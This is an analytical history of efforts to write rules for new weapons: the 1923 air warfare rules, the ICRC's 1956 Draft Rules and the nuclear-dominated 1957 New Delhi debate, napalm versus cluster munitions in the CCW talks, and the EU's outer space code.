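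Some readers thought the finished rules gave bombers too much freedom. Elbridge Colby, an American army captain, pointed out in 1925 that attackers had to direct their bombs at military objectives, but nothing required the bombs to land there. Even well-trained crews, he wrote, missed a thirty-foot target by sixty yards on average. He considered an attack lawful if 5% of the bombs hit the objective, wherever the other 95% fell. That reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to call off an attack that would bomb civilians indiscriminately. But the rules set no standard of accuracy, and the crew or its commanders decided whether an attack would be indiscriminate. Another American commentator, Paul Whitcomb Williams, called the rules "worse than useless" because they would let belligerents do lawfully what they might otherwise hesitate to do.

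*Legal technologies* largely agrees with Williams and adds that the drafters had European civilians in mind. Britain formally began policing Iraq from the air in October 1922, two months before the jurists met. Yet British and American lawyers took almost all their examples of civilian suffering from the bombing of European cities.

### Why no government ratified the rules

The jurists had written a basis for treaty negotiations that governments never held. Writers have disagreed ever since about why. Hanke (1993), in *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare*, cites several who blamed the peace movement of the time for concentrating on outlawing war rather than regulating it. A German author writing in 1929 blamed sheer malice.

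A less dramatic explanation is that no air force knew what it would be giving up. The commission rejected a complete ban because no state would risk "fettering its own liberty of action" while its enemies might remain free to bomb. Milder limits raised the same worry. In March 1938, a British defence committee warned that any agreement to restrict air attacks would be dangerous for Britain because an enemy could easily break it. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that trusts its rival so little does better to refuse.

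At the League of Nations' Disarmament Conference of 1932–1934, the United States made a more ambitious proposal, the Hoover Plan, which would have abolished all bombers. Delegates objected that a country could convert airliners into bombers in a crisis, so the ban would have required controls on civil aviation too. Some people in Britain wanted to give the bombers to an international air force instead. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces the popularity of this idea to the beliefs that international law could prevent war and that no defence could stop a bomber.

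The 1923 rules became attractive to people who wanted to keep bombers once abolishing them was under discussion. In July 1932 Britain's Air Ministry recommended adopting the rules, probably because it preferred a list of permitted targets to a ban on bombers. The conference agreed on neither the rules nor a ban. In November 1934 the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) still described the rules as the best thinking so far on any rules likely to become a convention.

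### What governments did with them anyway

In the 1930s, the League of Nations invoked the rules when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China. In a 1938 debate about Spain, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that international law already prohibited deliberate air attacks on civilians, as Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — II* recounts.

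In September 1938 Britain persuaded the League of Nations Assembly, in which 49 states were represented, to adopt three principles: intentional bombing of civilians is illegal, targets must be legitimate and identifiable military objectives, and attackers must not bomb nearby civilians through negligence (Hansard, 1939). In March 1939 a member of Parliament asked when the resolution would take effect, and the minister replied that the matter was under consideration.

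Britain's own bombing instructions went further. Hanke quotes a passage that calls it illegal to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target the crew cannot precisely locate. This excluded much of what Colby had defended. But the Air Ministry warned in its covering letter that the instructions did "not necessarily represent the policy" Britain would follow throughout a war. A separate British paper used Article 24, which had also served to restrain bombing, to show that planned attacks on German war industry had "the warrant of international law".

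Germany had left the League in 1933, but its rules for air warfare contained a nearly word-for-word translation of the League's third principle.

When the Second World War began, governments pledged not to attack civilians from the air, but the pledges did not last, and some made little difference even at the start. Mateusz Piątkowski, a Polish legal scholar, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that Germany bombed indiscriminately on a large scale between 1939 and 1941 and that the Allies did so from 1942. He concludes that any legal limits on air operations collapsed under the pressure of total war.

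The early restraint is weak evidence that the rules worked. A government that believed it could not stop enemy bombers had good reason to avoid provoking them, whatever the law required. Later, obeying the rules put a military at a disadvantage. Bombers could not reliably hit a factory without hitting the surrounding streets, so a strict reading of Article 24 would have protected much of the enemy's industry. Britain had kept open the option of changing course in its covering letter.

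### Had the rules become customary law?

If the 1923 rules had become customary law by 1939, they would have bound states even without ratification. Lawyers still disagree about whether both elements of custom, general practice and a sense of obligation, were present.

Hanke argued in a thesis that the rules had customary status. His best evidence is that states felt legally bound by them. Chamberlain presented the ban on attacking civilians as existing law, and the League's resolution called such attacks illegal. States also tended to justify their raids rather than deny that any rule applied. France, for example, defended its first large raid on German factories in 1915 by saying that they made poison gas. In 1963 a Tokyo court went further and treated the 1923 rules as customary law in a case about the atomic bombings.

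State practice is much harder to reconcile with a binding rule. Countries that helped write the rules had bombed towns in their colonies, and the wars in Spain and China brought more attacks on cities before 1939. Arthur Harris, a British official who later headed Bomber Command, objected in 1936 that the rules were "not internationally binding" because states had never accepted them. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals did not deal with the legality of bombing, so they left no judgment that might have settled the matter.

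The legal status of the rules probably differed from article to article. By 1938 several governments had said publicly that deliberately bombing civilians was illegal, so there is a reasonable case that Article 22's core prohibition had become law. There is much less evidence that they felt bound by Article 24's closed list of targets or its separate test for areas near the front. Even the League's resolution described its principles as a basis for restricting air warfare, which suggests that its supporters thought more rules were needed.

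### Is it worth writing rules before a weapon is used?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all these attempts. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but difficult to control by the time the harms are clear. Neil Renic, who studies the ethics and law of war, applied the dilemma to autonomous weapons in an article for the ICRC (2019). Renic thinks the best time to act is when a battle-ready version of the weapon is about to appear, rather than as early as possible.

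The history of blinding lasers supports this advice. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC tried to make the danger more vivid by comparing the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995, two laser weapons that could blind people went on sale. The United States cancelled its research programme and dropped its opposition to a ban. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits blinding laser weapons. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, 110 states had joined it by July 2024.

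Renic later presented a wider project at Oxford University on the timing of rules. It distinguishes rules made before a weapon's first use, while the weapon is new, and after long use. The project's argument for early rules, published in 2025, is based on the cases of explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers. It accepts that early rules are hard to get right, since nobody can predict how a weapon will develop and campaigners have no victims to point to. But it argues that people should judge an early rule both by its immediate effect and by what later lawmakers build on it.

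The project's best example is bullets. Britain began making expanding "dum-dum" bullets in the 1890s and argued that the St Petersburg ban did not cover them because they did not explode. Critics replied that they caused similar wounds and violated the spirit of the declaration. The Hague conference banned them in 1899, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. In the project's account, a narrow rule on one kind of bullet gave lawmakers a standard they could apply to the next. The project makes a similar claim about air warfare, that the rules of 1899, 1907 and 1923 failed to protect cities but preserved an idea that states returned to in 1977, when they agreed on binding rules for air attacks.

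It is hard to say what evidence would disprove this theory. An early rule that restrains states counts as a success, and one that fails can still count as a template for a later success, however many decades that takes. All three of the theory's cases ended in a binding treaty, a selection problem that also weakens Project Ploughshares' study. The destruction of cities between 1939 and 1945 might have led to the 1977 rules even if the jurists of 1923 had never met.

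The evidence that the 1923 rules shaped later law is mixed. Piątkowski regards their idea of a military objective, after some changes, as a cornerstone of today's law on targeting. Negotiators in the 1970s also debated whether the test for a military objective should vary with distance from the front, as it had in Article 24 of the rules. But Hanke notes that the ICRC's long commentary on the 1977 Protocols gives the rules only a brief paragraph, and that another leading commentary does not mention them. Lawmakers did not build steadily on the rules after the Second World War either. In 1949 the International Law Commission refused to revise the laws of war, arguing that war was now illegal, so the ICRC had to take up the drafting itself.

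The opposing view is that rules written in advance rarely restrain anyone once a weapon proves useful. In 1928 the American scholar M. W. Royse argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. In *Luftkrieg und Recht*, a history of the law of air warfare, Mensching (2022) likewise finds that humanitarian law played only a secondary role in limiting air warfare. Most of the cases here fit this view. States gave up blinding lasers partly because they expected little military benefit from them, and the leading air powers abandoned the balloon ban as soon as aircraft looked promising.

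Britain's conduct in 1907 shows that Royse's rule has exceptions, because a government may support a ban when it expects a weapon to help its rivals. But Britain could not persuade the states that expected to benefit from the weapon to support one. The early rules for air warfare probably influenced how later lawyers defined a lawful target more than they changed what bombers did in the war that followed.

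## How did nuclear weapons take over the debate on the Red Cross Draft Rules?

In October 1957 governments and Red Cross societies met in New Delhi to discuss twenty rules that the ICRC had drafted to protect civilians in war. Article 14 would have banned weapons whose effects their users cannot control, and delegates spent much of two days debating whether it should ban nuclear weapons by name. The conference then sent the whole text to governments, which barely reacted. This looks like crowding out, where one dispute takes up the time, votes or trust that a wider code needs. But some governments also disliked the limits on ordinary bombing, the ICRC had discouraged a detailed debate, and the Cold War had already divided the delegates.

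### From the Oslo request to the 1956 text

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians mainly once they are in enemy hands, for instance under occupation. The international lawyer Josef Kunz pointed out in *The 1956 Draft Rules of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1959) that the Convention contained no actual rules for the "general protection" of the civilian population. The ICRC returned to this problem in 1952 and called a meeting of experts in early 1954.

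In May 1954 the governors of the League of Red Cross Societies, the federation of national societies, met in Oslo. Several societies wanted to appeal to the great powers to give up atomic, chemical and bacteriological weapons. Red Cross conferences had already made such appeals in 1948 and 1952, and the Brazilian Red Cross thought another would achieve nothing. It proposed instead that the ICRC draft an addition to the existing conventions to protect civilians from these three kinds of warfare. The governors agreed, with no votes against and a few abstentions, so their instructions to the ICRC covered nuclear weapons.

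The ICRC circulated a first draft in June 1955, whose title referred to protection from "indiscriminate warfare". Some national societies objected to that phrase, and the ICRC dropped it after a second meeting of experts in May 1956. It also softened the article on weapons. A Soviet delegate later called the new wording a step backwards. Romania's delegate rejected the idea that a precise text would put governments off or hamper UN negotiations, which suggests the ICRC had worried about both.

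The experts of 1956 unanimously wanted a draft treaty, but the ICRC called its text "rules" because governments had not taken part in the preparatory work as they had before 1949. It still hoped the rules would one day become a treaty. It published them with a commentary in September 1956 and sent them to governments and national societies the following month, a year before the conference.

### What the twenty articles covered

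Most of the ICRC's *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956) concerned attacks with conventional weapons. The rules applied to civil wars as well as wars between states. They defined civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and their auxiliary organisations who takes no part in the fighting.

Article 6 prohibited attacks on civilians, whether to terrorise them or for any other reason, but civilians close to a military objective had to accept the risk of an attack on it. Under Article 7, a target had to belong to a listed category of military importance, and its destruction had to offer a military advantage at the time. The jurists of 1923 had also used a closed list. This time the list was to go in an annex, but nobody drafted the annex, according to a note in the University of Minnesota's copy of the text, *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957).

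Articles 8 and 9 contained early versions of today's rules on proportionality and precautions. If several targets offered the same military advantage, the commander had to choose the one that could be attacked with the least danger to civilians. The crew had to break off an attack if they saw that they could not comply with these rules.

Article 10 was aimed at area bombing. It would have barred an attacker from treating an area as a single target if it contained several military targets set apart from one another with homes between them.

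Other articles put duties on the defender. Governments had to keep troops and military stores out of towns as far as possible and could not use civilians to shield a target. After the fighting, they had to hand over maps of their minefields. The text also set conditions for declaring an "open town" and invited states to agree on protection for dams, dikes and nuclear power stations. Article 19 obliged states to try offenders or hand them over to another state for trial, but the ICRC described that article and the one on supervision as rough outlines.

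### What Article 14 prohibited

Article 14 banned weapons by their effects. It covered any weapon that could endanger civilians because its effects might spread further than anyone foresaw, or might escape the user's control "either in space or in time". For example, gas can drift from a battlefield into a town, and fallout can make farmland dangerous for years. The article mentioned incendiary, chemical, bacteriological and radioactive agents as possible causes of such effects. It also covered delayed-action weapons that could harm civilians, and left room for separate bans on particular weapons.

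Article 14 did not specify whether it prohibited every nuclear weapon. I. Müller, a Swedish government delegate, said that a heavy atomic weapon would spread deadly fallout over a wide area if it exploded near the ground, but not if it exploded high up. On that reasoning, Article 14 would prohibit the low explosion, and an attacker planning the high one would still have to satisfy the articles on precautions and proportionality. That would be nearly impossible near a city, and Müller concluded that the rules as a whole prohibited heavy atomic weapons there.

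Delegates interpreted Article 14 differently. Indonesia accepted it on the understanding that it included atomic weapons, and Brazil thought it already covered all indiscriminate warfare. Czechoslovakia feared that a future aggressor could exploit its vagueness. Alfred Gruenther, the retired general who led the American Red Cross, said that Articles 8, 9, 10 and 14 together virtually prohibited the use of atomic weapons. Governments that wanted a ban therefore found the article too weak, and the others found it too strong.

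### Siordet's case for principles

Frédéric Siordet, the ICRC's vice-president, presented the rules on the first morning and explained why the ICRC had written principles instead of a catalogue of permitted and forbidden weapons. His speech opens the debate in the verbatim account, the ICRC's *Final Record concerning the Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1958).

A ban on nuclear weapons, he said, would leave out every other device that could kill many civilians if used in certain ways. The United Nations had also been discussing such a ban for years. The Red Cross had no competence in strategy or nuclear science, and its concern was the people who needed protection. Principles would apply to any weapon, including those "yet to be invented". A French delegate, Paul-Émile Naggiar, later gave this last point some support by speculating that ultrasonic waves might one day replace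 lethal radiation.

The argument is sound but incomplete. The history of explosive bullets supports it, since Britain could argue that its expanding bullets fell outside a ban on exploding ones. But a principle about uncontrollable effects has to apply to the weapons that exist, and in 1957 everyone was thinking of the atomic bomb. By not naming the bomb in Article 14, the ICRC left delegates to debate its legality at the conference.

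Siordet also asked delegates to leave the details alone. The ICRC's draft resolution asked the conference to support the principles underlying the rules, rather than formally approve the rules themselves, and to let the ICRC prepare the ground for an international agreement. He argued that only governments and their experts could write a treaty, that a few days of redrafting might distort the text, and that votes on particular provisions did "not matter at present".

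### Two days of debate

John MacAulay of the Canadian Red Cross chaired the commission that took up the rules on 29 October. The Red Cross statutes forbade political debate, so he warned that he would rule political remarks out of order and exclude the press if speakers sought publicity. He then opened discussion of the ICRC's resolution.

J. Cech of Czechoslovakia replied first, and wanted Article 14 to prohibit nuclear, bacteriological and chemical weapons by name. He argued that existing law already made atomic bombs illegal, because it banned poison weapons and the destruction of part of an ethnic group. Aura Mesaros of Romania proposed a ban on all thermonuclear weapons, in the air, at sea or on land. MacAulay told both that they were proposing changes to the rules, while the commission was debating a resolution. The commission would turn to their texts only if it failed to adopt a resolution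 on the rules as a whole.

Juliusz Katz-Suchy, the Polish ambassador, called it premature to approve rules that the commission had not yet reviewed. He asked MacAulay to postpone the vote until delegates had gone through the rules article by article. The Soviet delegate Oleg Khlestov agreed and suggested small study groups. MacAulay saw no merit in either suggestion, because delegates could already comment on any article. Tom Sloper of Brazil warned that an article-by-article debate would keep the delegates there for three months.

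Other governments wanted to weaken Article 14 or remove it. The Philippines proposed to preserve the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence. Peru's delegate supported the rules but had instructions to oppose any approval of Article 14. China, by contrast, wanted an express ban on nuclear weapons to be the main theme of the text.

At the second meeting, that afternoon, MacAulay explained that under his ruling every suggestion would stay in the record. But if the resolution passed, the rules would go forward unchanged and the discussion would end.

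Emil Sandström, president of the Swedish Red Cross, then proposed a more cautious resolution on behalf of four Nordic societies. The conference would support the rules' "objectives" instead of their "underlying principles" and send the text to governments, but would no longer ask the ICRC to prepare an agreement. Sandström said that a detailed discussion of Article 14 would force the Red Cross to take sides in the UN's disarmament talks. Gruenther made the same point. He thought the Red Cross should support neither the governments that wanted to ban atomic weapons unconditionally nor those that wanted to ban them only as part of general disarmament.

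Colonel Draper, speaking for the British government, backed Sandström for legal reasons. He said his government had found several defects in the text, some of them substantial, and singled out Article 19 because it would bring parts of the law of war into national criminal law. André François-Poncet of the French Red Cross was more open about the military stakes, warning that an unconditional ban on atomic weapons could weaken some countries and strengthen others that had far larger conventional forces.

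On the second morning, Lieutenant-General Schepers of the Netherlands Red Cross criticised the text almost article by article. He said no government would accept it as a treaty in its present form. He wanted to confine it to attacks on land targets because he believed it would otherwise outlaw naval blockades. He also thought Article 10 went too far, since it would protect an area even if the homes between the targets were empty.

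Schepers wanted to delete Article 14. He argued that governments obeyed the ban on dum-dum bullets because they believed that using them was wrong, and he saw no sign that governments with atomic weapons felt the same way about using atomic weapons. He also argued that a rule they would break in a crisis would reduce respect for the rules they now kept.

The Swiss delegate Karl Brunner called Sandström's proposal "two steps backward". He suggested discussing the articles one by one without voting, so that the ICRC would have detailed comments to work from. This would have addressed much of the worry about divisive votes, but the commission did not take up his suggestion. Yugoslavia's Pavle Gregorić complained that the Red Cross was "withdrawing from the humanitarian battlefield".

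By the fourth meeting, on the afternoon of 30 October, MacAulay had told delegates that everything worth saying had been said. László Réczei of Hungary explained amendments he had submitted three days earlier, which the secretariat had still not distributed. None concerned nuclear weapons. He wanted to delete Article 17, for instance, because he thought the general rules protected dams better than an invitation to negotiate about them. Octavian Belea of Romania objected to the many exceptions in the text, such as the duty to warn civilians only "whenever the circumstances allow". No later speaker took up these points. Five countries moved to close the debate, and nobody objected.

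### How the resolution lost its force

François-Poncet complained that the proposed resolution was like weak tea. He wanted it to open with an appeal to free people from the threat of war and weapons of mass destruction. MacAulay put him on a drafting committee that also included Sandström, Schepers, Katz-Suchy, the ICRC and MacAulay himself. The committee produced a text that evening and weakened it during the coffee break the next morning.

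| Subject | ICRC's proposal | Committee's first text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening appeal | None | Against the threat of war and weapons of mass destruction | Against the threat of war |
| New rules for civilians | "Desirable" | "Necessary" | "Highly desirable" |
| What the conference supports | The draft's underlying principles | The draft's objectives | The draft's objectives |
| The ICRC's task | Prepare an international agreement based on the draft | Continue its efforts to protect civilians | Continue its efforts to protect civilians |
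| Next step | Attach the debate and proposals to the draft | Send everything to governments | Send everything to governments |

The Soviet and Czechoslovak delegates objected to the removal of the words on mass destruction. MacAulay replied that "threat of war" already covered every kind of war. The change to the ICRC's task mattered more for the Draft Rules. The ICRC had asked for a mandate to work towards a treaty based on its draft, but received only general encouragement, with no mention of a treaty or of the draft as a basis for one.

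The Soviet Union tried to restore some of this with an amendment asking the ICRC to prepare a more complete draft "within the shortest time possible". The commission rejected it by 61 votes to 24, with 8 abstentions, and then adopted the resolution by 115 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. Gregorić later explained that Yugoslavia had abstained because the resolution removed the matter from the Red Cross's control and provided for no further action. He nevertheless joined the majority on 6 November, when the full conference adopted the text as Resolution XIII by 110 votes to none.

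Such a vote is weak evidence of support for the rules. Governments that wanted to ban the bomb and governments that intended to keep it could both vote for Resolution XIII, because it did not require them to do anything or set a deadline for their replies.

### How much of the debate was about nuclear weapons?

The written amendments suggest a fairly broad interest in the rules. Eight delegations submitted 28 proposals, counting one for each article a delegation wanted to change. Only five (18%) concerned Article 14, though that was more than for any other article. The preamble and Article 6, on the immunity of civilians, received three each, and Articles 2, 7 and 17 received two each. The other eleven proposals each concerned a different article, including one proposed new article.

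This count leaves out most Western objections. Seven of the eight delegations came from communist states, and the eighth was Austria. Nobody submitted a written amendment to Articles 8, 9 or 10, although American, French, Dutch and Swedish delegates raised those articles in speeches. Schepers alone proposed changes to about a dozen articles in a speech. Adding his proposals would reduce Article 14's share further.

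According to the ICRC, 62 delegates from 47 countries spoke on the rules. By a rough count, delegates from 33 of those countries brought up Article 14, nuclear weapons or weapons of mass destruction in general. Several of the others, including those from Britain and New Zealand, referred to the UN's talks without naming nuclear weapons. Delegates from only about a dozen countries specifically discussed any article other than Article 14, some of them briefly. One of them, Gruenther, mentioned Articles 8, 9 and 10 only because of their effect on atomic weapons.

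The two counts differ because of MacAulay's ruling. The commission never debated or voted on any amendment to the rules, so a proposal about dams or minefields had no effect unless other speakers chose to discuss it, and nearly all of them discussed nuclear weapons instead.

Kunz listed nine communist delegations as sharing a position on Article 14, and added that Burma and Syria agreed with them. The six delegations he listed as wanting to go through the rules article by article were also all communist. Those preferring a general debate included Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden. According to Kunz, Yugoslavia always took an independent line.

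### The silence after 1958

The ICRC published the record in April 1958 so that governments could consider the rules alongside the debate and amendments. In its later introduction to the text, the ICRC reports "virtually no reaction by governments" and says it could therefore take no further action at the time. Many of the provisions resemble articles that governments adopted in 1977.

Some delegates had expected more from the draft. A Japanese government delegate argued that it could guide states even without a treaty, as the air warfare rules of 1923 had done. Brazil hoped for a conference of governments before the Red Cross met again.

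Resolution XIII gave governments little reason to answer. Switzerland had proposed that governments send their comments to the ICRC as soon as possible, and that the ICRC then approach them about a treaty. No other proposal set out a next step for both governments and the ICRC. Switzerland and Brazil both withdrew their texts so that the commission could reach unanimity, but the governments whose votes they sought then did nothing.

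A government's silence is not enough to show why it ignored the rules. It might have wanted to keep its nuclear weapons, disliked the limits on bombing, or been waiting for the UN. Interest in the text was also low before the debate began. Siordet told the conference on the first morning that many societies had commented on the 1955 draft, but only two or three had given detailed opinions on the 1956 version.

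### Would the rules have failed anyway?

There is good evidence that the nuclear dispute reduced support for the rules. Peru approved of the rest of the text. El Salvador's delegate had orders to vote against any motion to prohibit atomic weapons, but urged the conference to accept the rules as Red Cross principles. Pakistan's delegate said nobody had questioned the fundamental soundness of any rule, and asked the conference to leave thermonuclear weapons to the UN. Sandström cited the dispute over Article 14 as a reason not to ask the ICRC to continue preparing an agreement, so in his case the dispute directly weakened the mandate for the other nineteen articles.

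Pakistan's delegate was too generous, though. Schepers's complaints about blockades and area bombing had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Müller, who supported protection in principle, pointed out that proportionality was a poor basis for criminal trials because an attacker and the people under attack would judge it differently. Naggiar reserved France's position on Articles 8, 9, 10 and 19 as well as 14. Removing Article 14 would not have resolved these objections, which came from countries whose air forces or legal advisers would have had to apply the rules.

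It is hard to say how many Western governments shared the non-nuclear objections. The articles that limited ordinary bombing also limited nuclear attacks on cities, so a government could oppose Article 9 for either reason. Gruenther objected to the limits on nuclear weapons, while Schepers mostly raised other objections. Naggiar did not explain his reservations article by article.

The ICRC's caution also contributed. It had circulated its draft resolution before the conference, and before any delegate had spoken about nuclear weapons, Siordet advised against detailed discussion. Even a conference that cared equally about all twenty articles would probably not have revised them. Khlestov pointed out that the Red Cross had prepared the text of a Geneva Convention at its Stockholm conference in 1948. Siordet replied that governments had by then approved the ICRC's proposals and lent it their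 experts. The distinction is fair, but it does not explain why the commission ignored Brunner's offer to discuss the articles without voting. Fear of a nuclear quarrel probably made delegates more willing to accept the ICRC's procedure.

Cold War rivalry explains the positions on Article 14 better than whether a state had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all had them, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban them by name while the other two supported Sandström. François-Poncet's remark about conventional forces suggests that they differed because a ban would have weakened the West more. Britain had made a similar calculation when it backed the balloon ban in 1907. So although a weapon's main users are expected to resist a specific code, a user may support one if its rivals depend on the weapon more.

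But the blocs would not necessarily have split over every text. Governments from both sides had agreed on the Geneva Conventions in 1949, and Gruenther counted 69 nations that had accepted them by the time of the conference. In New Delhi, nobody on either side defended attacks on civilians, Hungary supported a Dutch proposal to simplify Article 6, and Poland helped draft the final resolution.

The focus on nuclear weapons therefore explains the debate better than it explains the silence that followed. It took up most of the speakers' attention and helped turn a request for a treaty into a vague mandate. The evidence does not show that governments would have adopted the other nineteen articles had nuclear weapons not dominated the debate, and the objections to the limits on bombing suggest that several would have asked for large changes.

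Delegates had a chance to test this on the first afternoon, when Réczei, who himself wanted an immediate nuclear ban, suggested that a study group examine the amendments but leave out political ones, such as those on Article 14. This would have set the dispute aside so that work on the rest could go on. The proposal came from a Soviet ally, and no Western delegate took it up. Articles 8, 9 and 10 might still have caused trouble, because they would have restricted nuclear attacks even without Article 14.

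## When does one dispute crowd out a wider code, and what prevents it?

The nuclear dispute in New Delhi took up the delegates' time and gave some governments a reason to weaken a text they otherwise liked. More meeting days help if a dispute has only used up time, but not if governments have already decided how to vote because of one clause.

### Telling crowding out from plain opposition

A dispute can crowd out a wider code in at least four ways, which leave different evidence behind.

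| What the dispute does | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It uses up the meeting time | Delegates never reach the other articles, and work speeds up once the dispute ends | Delegates have time left and still avoid the other articles |
| States vote on the whole text because of one issue | Opponents change their votes when drafters remove the clause | Opponents keep opposing the text after drafters remove the clause |
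| States read the code as a rival's device | They accept similar rules from a neutral author | They reject similar rules whoever proposes them |
| Less notorious weapons escape notice | Among equally harmful weapons, differences in attention come before differences in regulation | States examine the neglected weapon closely and refuse to limit it |

A government that dislikes an entire code may attack the one clause on which it has the most allies, so its speeches are poor evidence of its motives. Its actions once the clause is changed or removed as it wanted are much better evidence, but they often can't be observed because the disputed clause tends to stay in the text until the talks end.

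### Napalm and cluster munitions

In the talks that led to the CCW in 1980, governments agreed to restrict napalm but not cluster munitions, although the two weapons did similar harm. Napalm is a sticky fuel that burns deep into the body. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, some of which explode long after the fighting has ended. When negotiations began in 1978, governments had proposals to restrict seven types of weapon, including cluster munitions. They agreed on protocols for three: undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons such as napalm.

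Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, attributes the difference to salience, which she defines as the amount of attention an issue receives. She chose these two weapons because they were alike in other respects that might have mattered. Both caused severe injuries and many deaths, armed forces used both on a massive scale in Vietnam, and the same international bodies discussed both.

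To measure attention, Rosert coded articles in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from January 1945 to 10 October 1980, the day states adopted the convention. She did the same with records from the ICRC's conferences, the UN General Assembly and the CCW talks. In the newspapers, napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions. Demonstrations, public statements and other campaigning against napalm appeared 14 times as often as campaigning against cluster munitions, and statements blaming particular users or producers appeared eight times as often.

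The order of events matters more to her argument than these ratios do. During the Korean War, daily military bulletins mentioned napalm in neutral terms for a year before newspapers carried criticism of its users, and for almost two years before they reported any campaigning. Then one article described a napalm victim in detail, and readers and churches protested. When the United States entered the Vietnam War, the public already knew the weapon, and protest grew quickly. Coverage of anti-war demonstrations never mentioned cluster munitions. Attention to them peaked in 1978, after Israel used American-supplied ones against civilian targets in Lebanon, but no further events sustained it.

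Critics of napalm and cluster munitions cited similar harms, including death, injury and harm to children. But people associated napalm with fire and feared being burned to death, while reports on cluster munitions seldom explained what the bomblets did to the human body.

The UN Secretaries-General followed public attention. They called for limits on napalm in 1970 and devoted a report to it in 1972, but did not campaign against cluster munitions. In General Assembly debates, napalm received about 20 times as much attention as cluster munitions. The ICRC reviewed weapons more systematically and put both on the agenda of its expert talks. Seven states led by Sweden then pressed for bans on both, and the gap narrowed. Napalm received 5.8 times as much attention as cluster munitions at the first session and 2.6 times as much at the next.

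The proposal on cluster munitions met resistance at Lugano in 1976. The seven states lost interest in it, and delegates turned to weapons they seemed more likely to agree on. When governments prepared the CCW negotiations, only Mexico still proposed a ban on cluster munitions, and the other delegates were busy settling details of the remaining drafts.

Rosert concludes that early attention affects which issues organisations adopt, how easily people mobilise and whether anyone notices the arguments. She doesn't claim attention is sufficient or that it matters in every case. The events at Lugano complicate her explanation, because governments had noticed cluster munitions by then and some objected to restricting them. Her best answer is that restrictions on napalm met resistance too. The United States and the Soviet Union gave way only in the final days of the talks, under pressure from the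 seven-state group and with the Vietnam protests still in delegates' minds.

The protocol on undetectable fragments is harder to fit into Rosert's account. She does not measure public attention to those weapons, but it was probably low, and governments banned them anyway. Low attention may therefore block a rule only when armed forces value the weapon.

Rosert's evidence also shows more clearly that cluster munitions were neglected than that napalm displaced them. They might have stayed obscure even if nobody had ever used napalm. Her dissertation tested a stronger claim, summarised in HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, that the norms against incendiary weapons and landmines themselves helped cluster munitions escape a ban. If that is right, a successful rule on one weapon can make a similar weapon look acceptable.

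### Why campaigners adopt some weapons and not others

Campaigners have won several bans on particular weapons since the early 1990s, while at least as many comparable weapons have attracted no campaign. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, argues that decisions made inside the best-connected campaigning organisations are an important part of the explanation. If those organisations decline an issue, it may never reach governments, however serious the harm.

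On the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter wrote that relations among campaigners shape the global agenda as much as relations between campaigners and states. In *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter discusses depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, and advises scholars to study how central organisations choose issues, not only whether a network exists around an issue.

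According to this theory, crowding out happens long before a diplomatic conference. An organisation with a small staff that chooses one weapon has less time for others, and conference records won't include the ones it turned down. A fair test would compare weapons that get similar public attention but different treatment from central organisations.

Rosert's history supports part of the argument but also shows its limits. The Secretaries-General ignored cluster munitions, which fits the theory, since few people were discussing them. But the ICRC, which is about as central as an organisation can be in this field, did take up the issue in the 1970s. Its support got cluster munitions onto the agenda but could not keep them there once the sponsoring states gave up.

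### The European space code

The European Union spent seven years on a code for outer space that never reached formal negotiations. It began the work in 2008, in response to a General Assembly resolution asking for ways to build confidence among states active in space. Recently renewed anti-satellite weapons activity had added to the concern.

Most of the European Union's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014) dealt with safety and information sharing. States that endorsed it would notify others of launches, risky manoeuvres and possible collisions. They would also limit long-lasting debris, share information on their space policies every year, and consult any state that feared harm from their activities.

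Only two of the draft's 111 numbered items mentioned self-defence. One reaffirmed the right to it. The other asked states not to damage or destroy space objects except for safety, to reduce debris, or in action that the UN Charter justifies, "including the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence".

More than 80 states took part in consultations in Kiev, Bangkok and Luxembourg in 2013 and 2014. Irsten's *The consultation process for the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space* reports that Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the EU's members had endorsed the draft code before the first meeting. Russia, China, India, Brazil and others complained that the EU had not consulted them enough. Brazil, Chile, China, Mexico and Pakistan also warned that the draft's references to self-defence could encourage an arms race in space. France, Italy, Estonia, Australia and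 the United States replied that the wording was consistent with the UN Charter.

In Luxembourg, China offered a compromise that would keep the reference to the Charter but drop the reference to self-defence. Canada and Germany supported it. The change would have had little legal effect, because the Charter already recognises the right of self-defence. So the clause alone need not have defeated the code, although states still disagreed about self-defence a year later.

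In October 2014 the EU announced that it was ready to negotiate, but several countries wanted more time (Farnsworth, 2014, *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code*). Delegates from 109 states came to New York in July 2015 for what the EU had billed as negotiations. At the start of the week they agreed to change the programme to discussions only, according to the chair's summary (Marchisio, 2015, *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*).

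Much of the meeting then concerned where to negotiate. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa issued a joint statement calling for consensus talks within the UN, with a clear mandate and no deadline. Every available forum had drawbacks:

- The Conference on Disarmament had 65 members, gave priority to treaties and had been deadlocked for years.
- The UN's space committee had technical expertise, but it dealt with civilian uses and also had a restricted membership.
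- The General Assembly included every state, but it would first have to agree on a mandate.
- A process outside the UN could admit any state and move faster, but many governments would not accept one.

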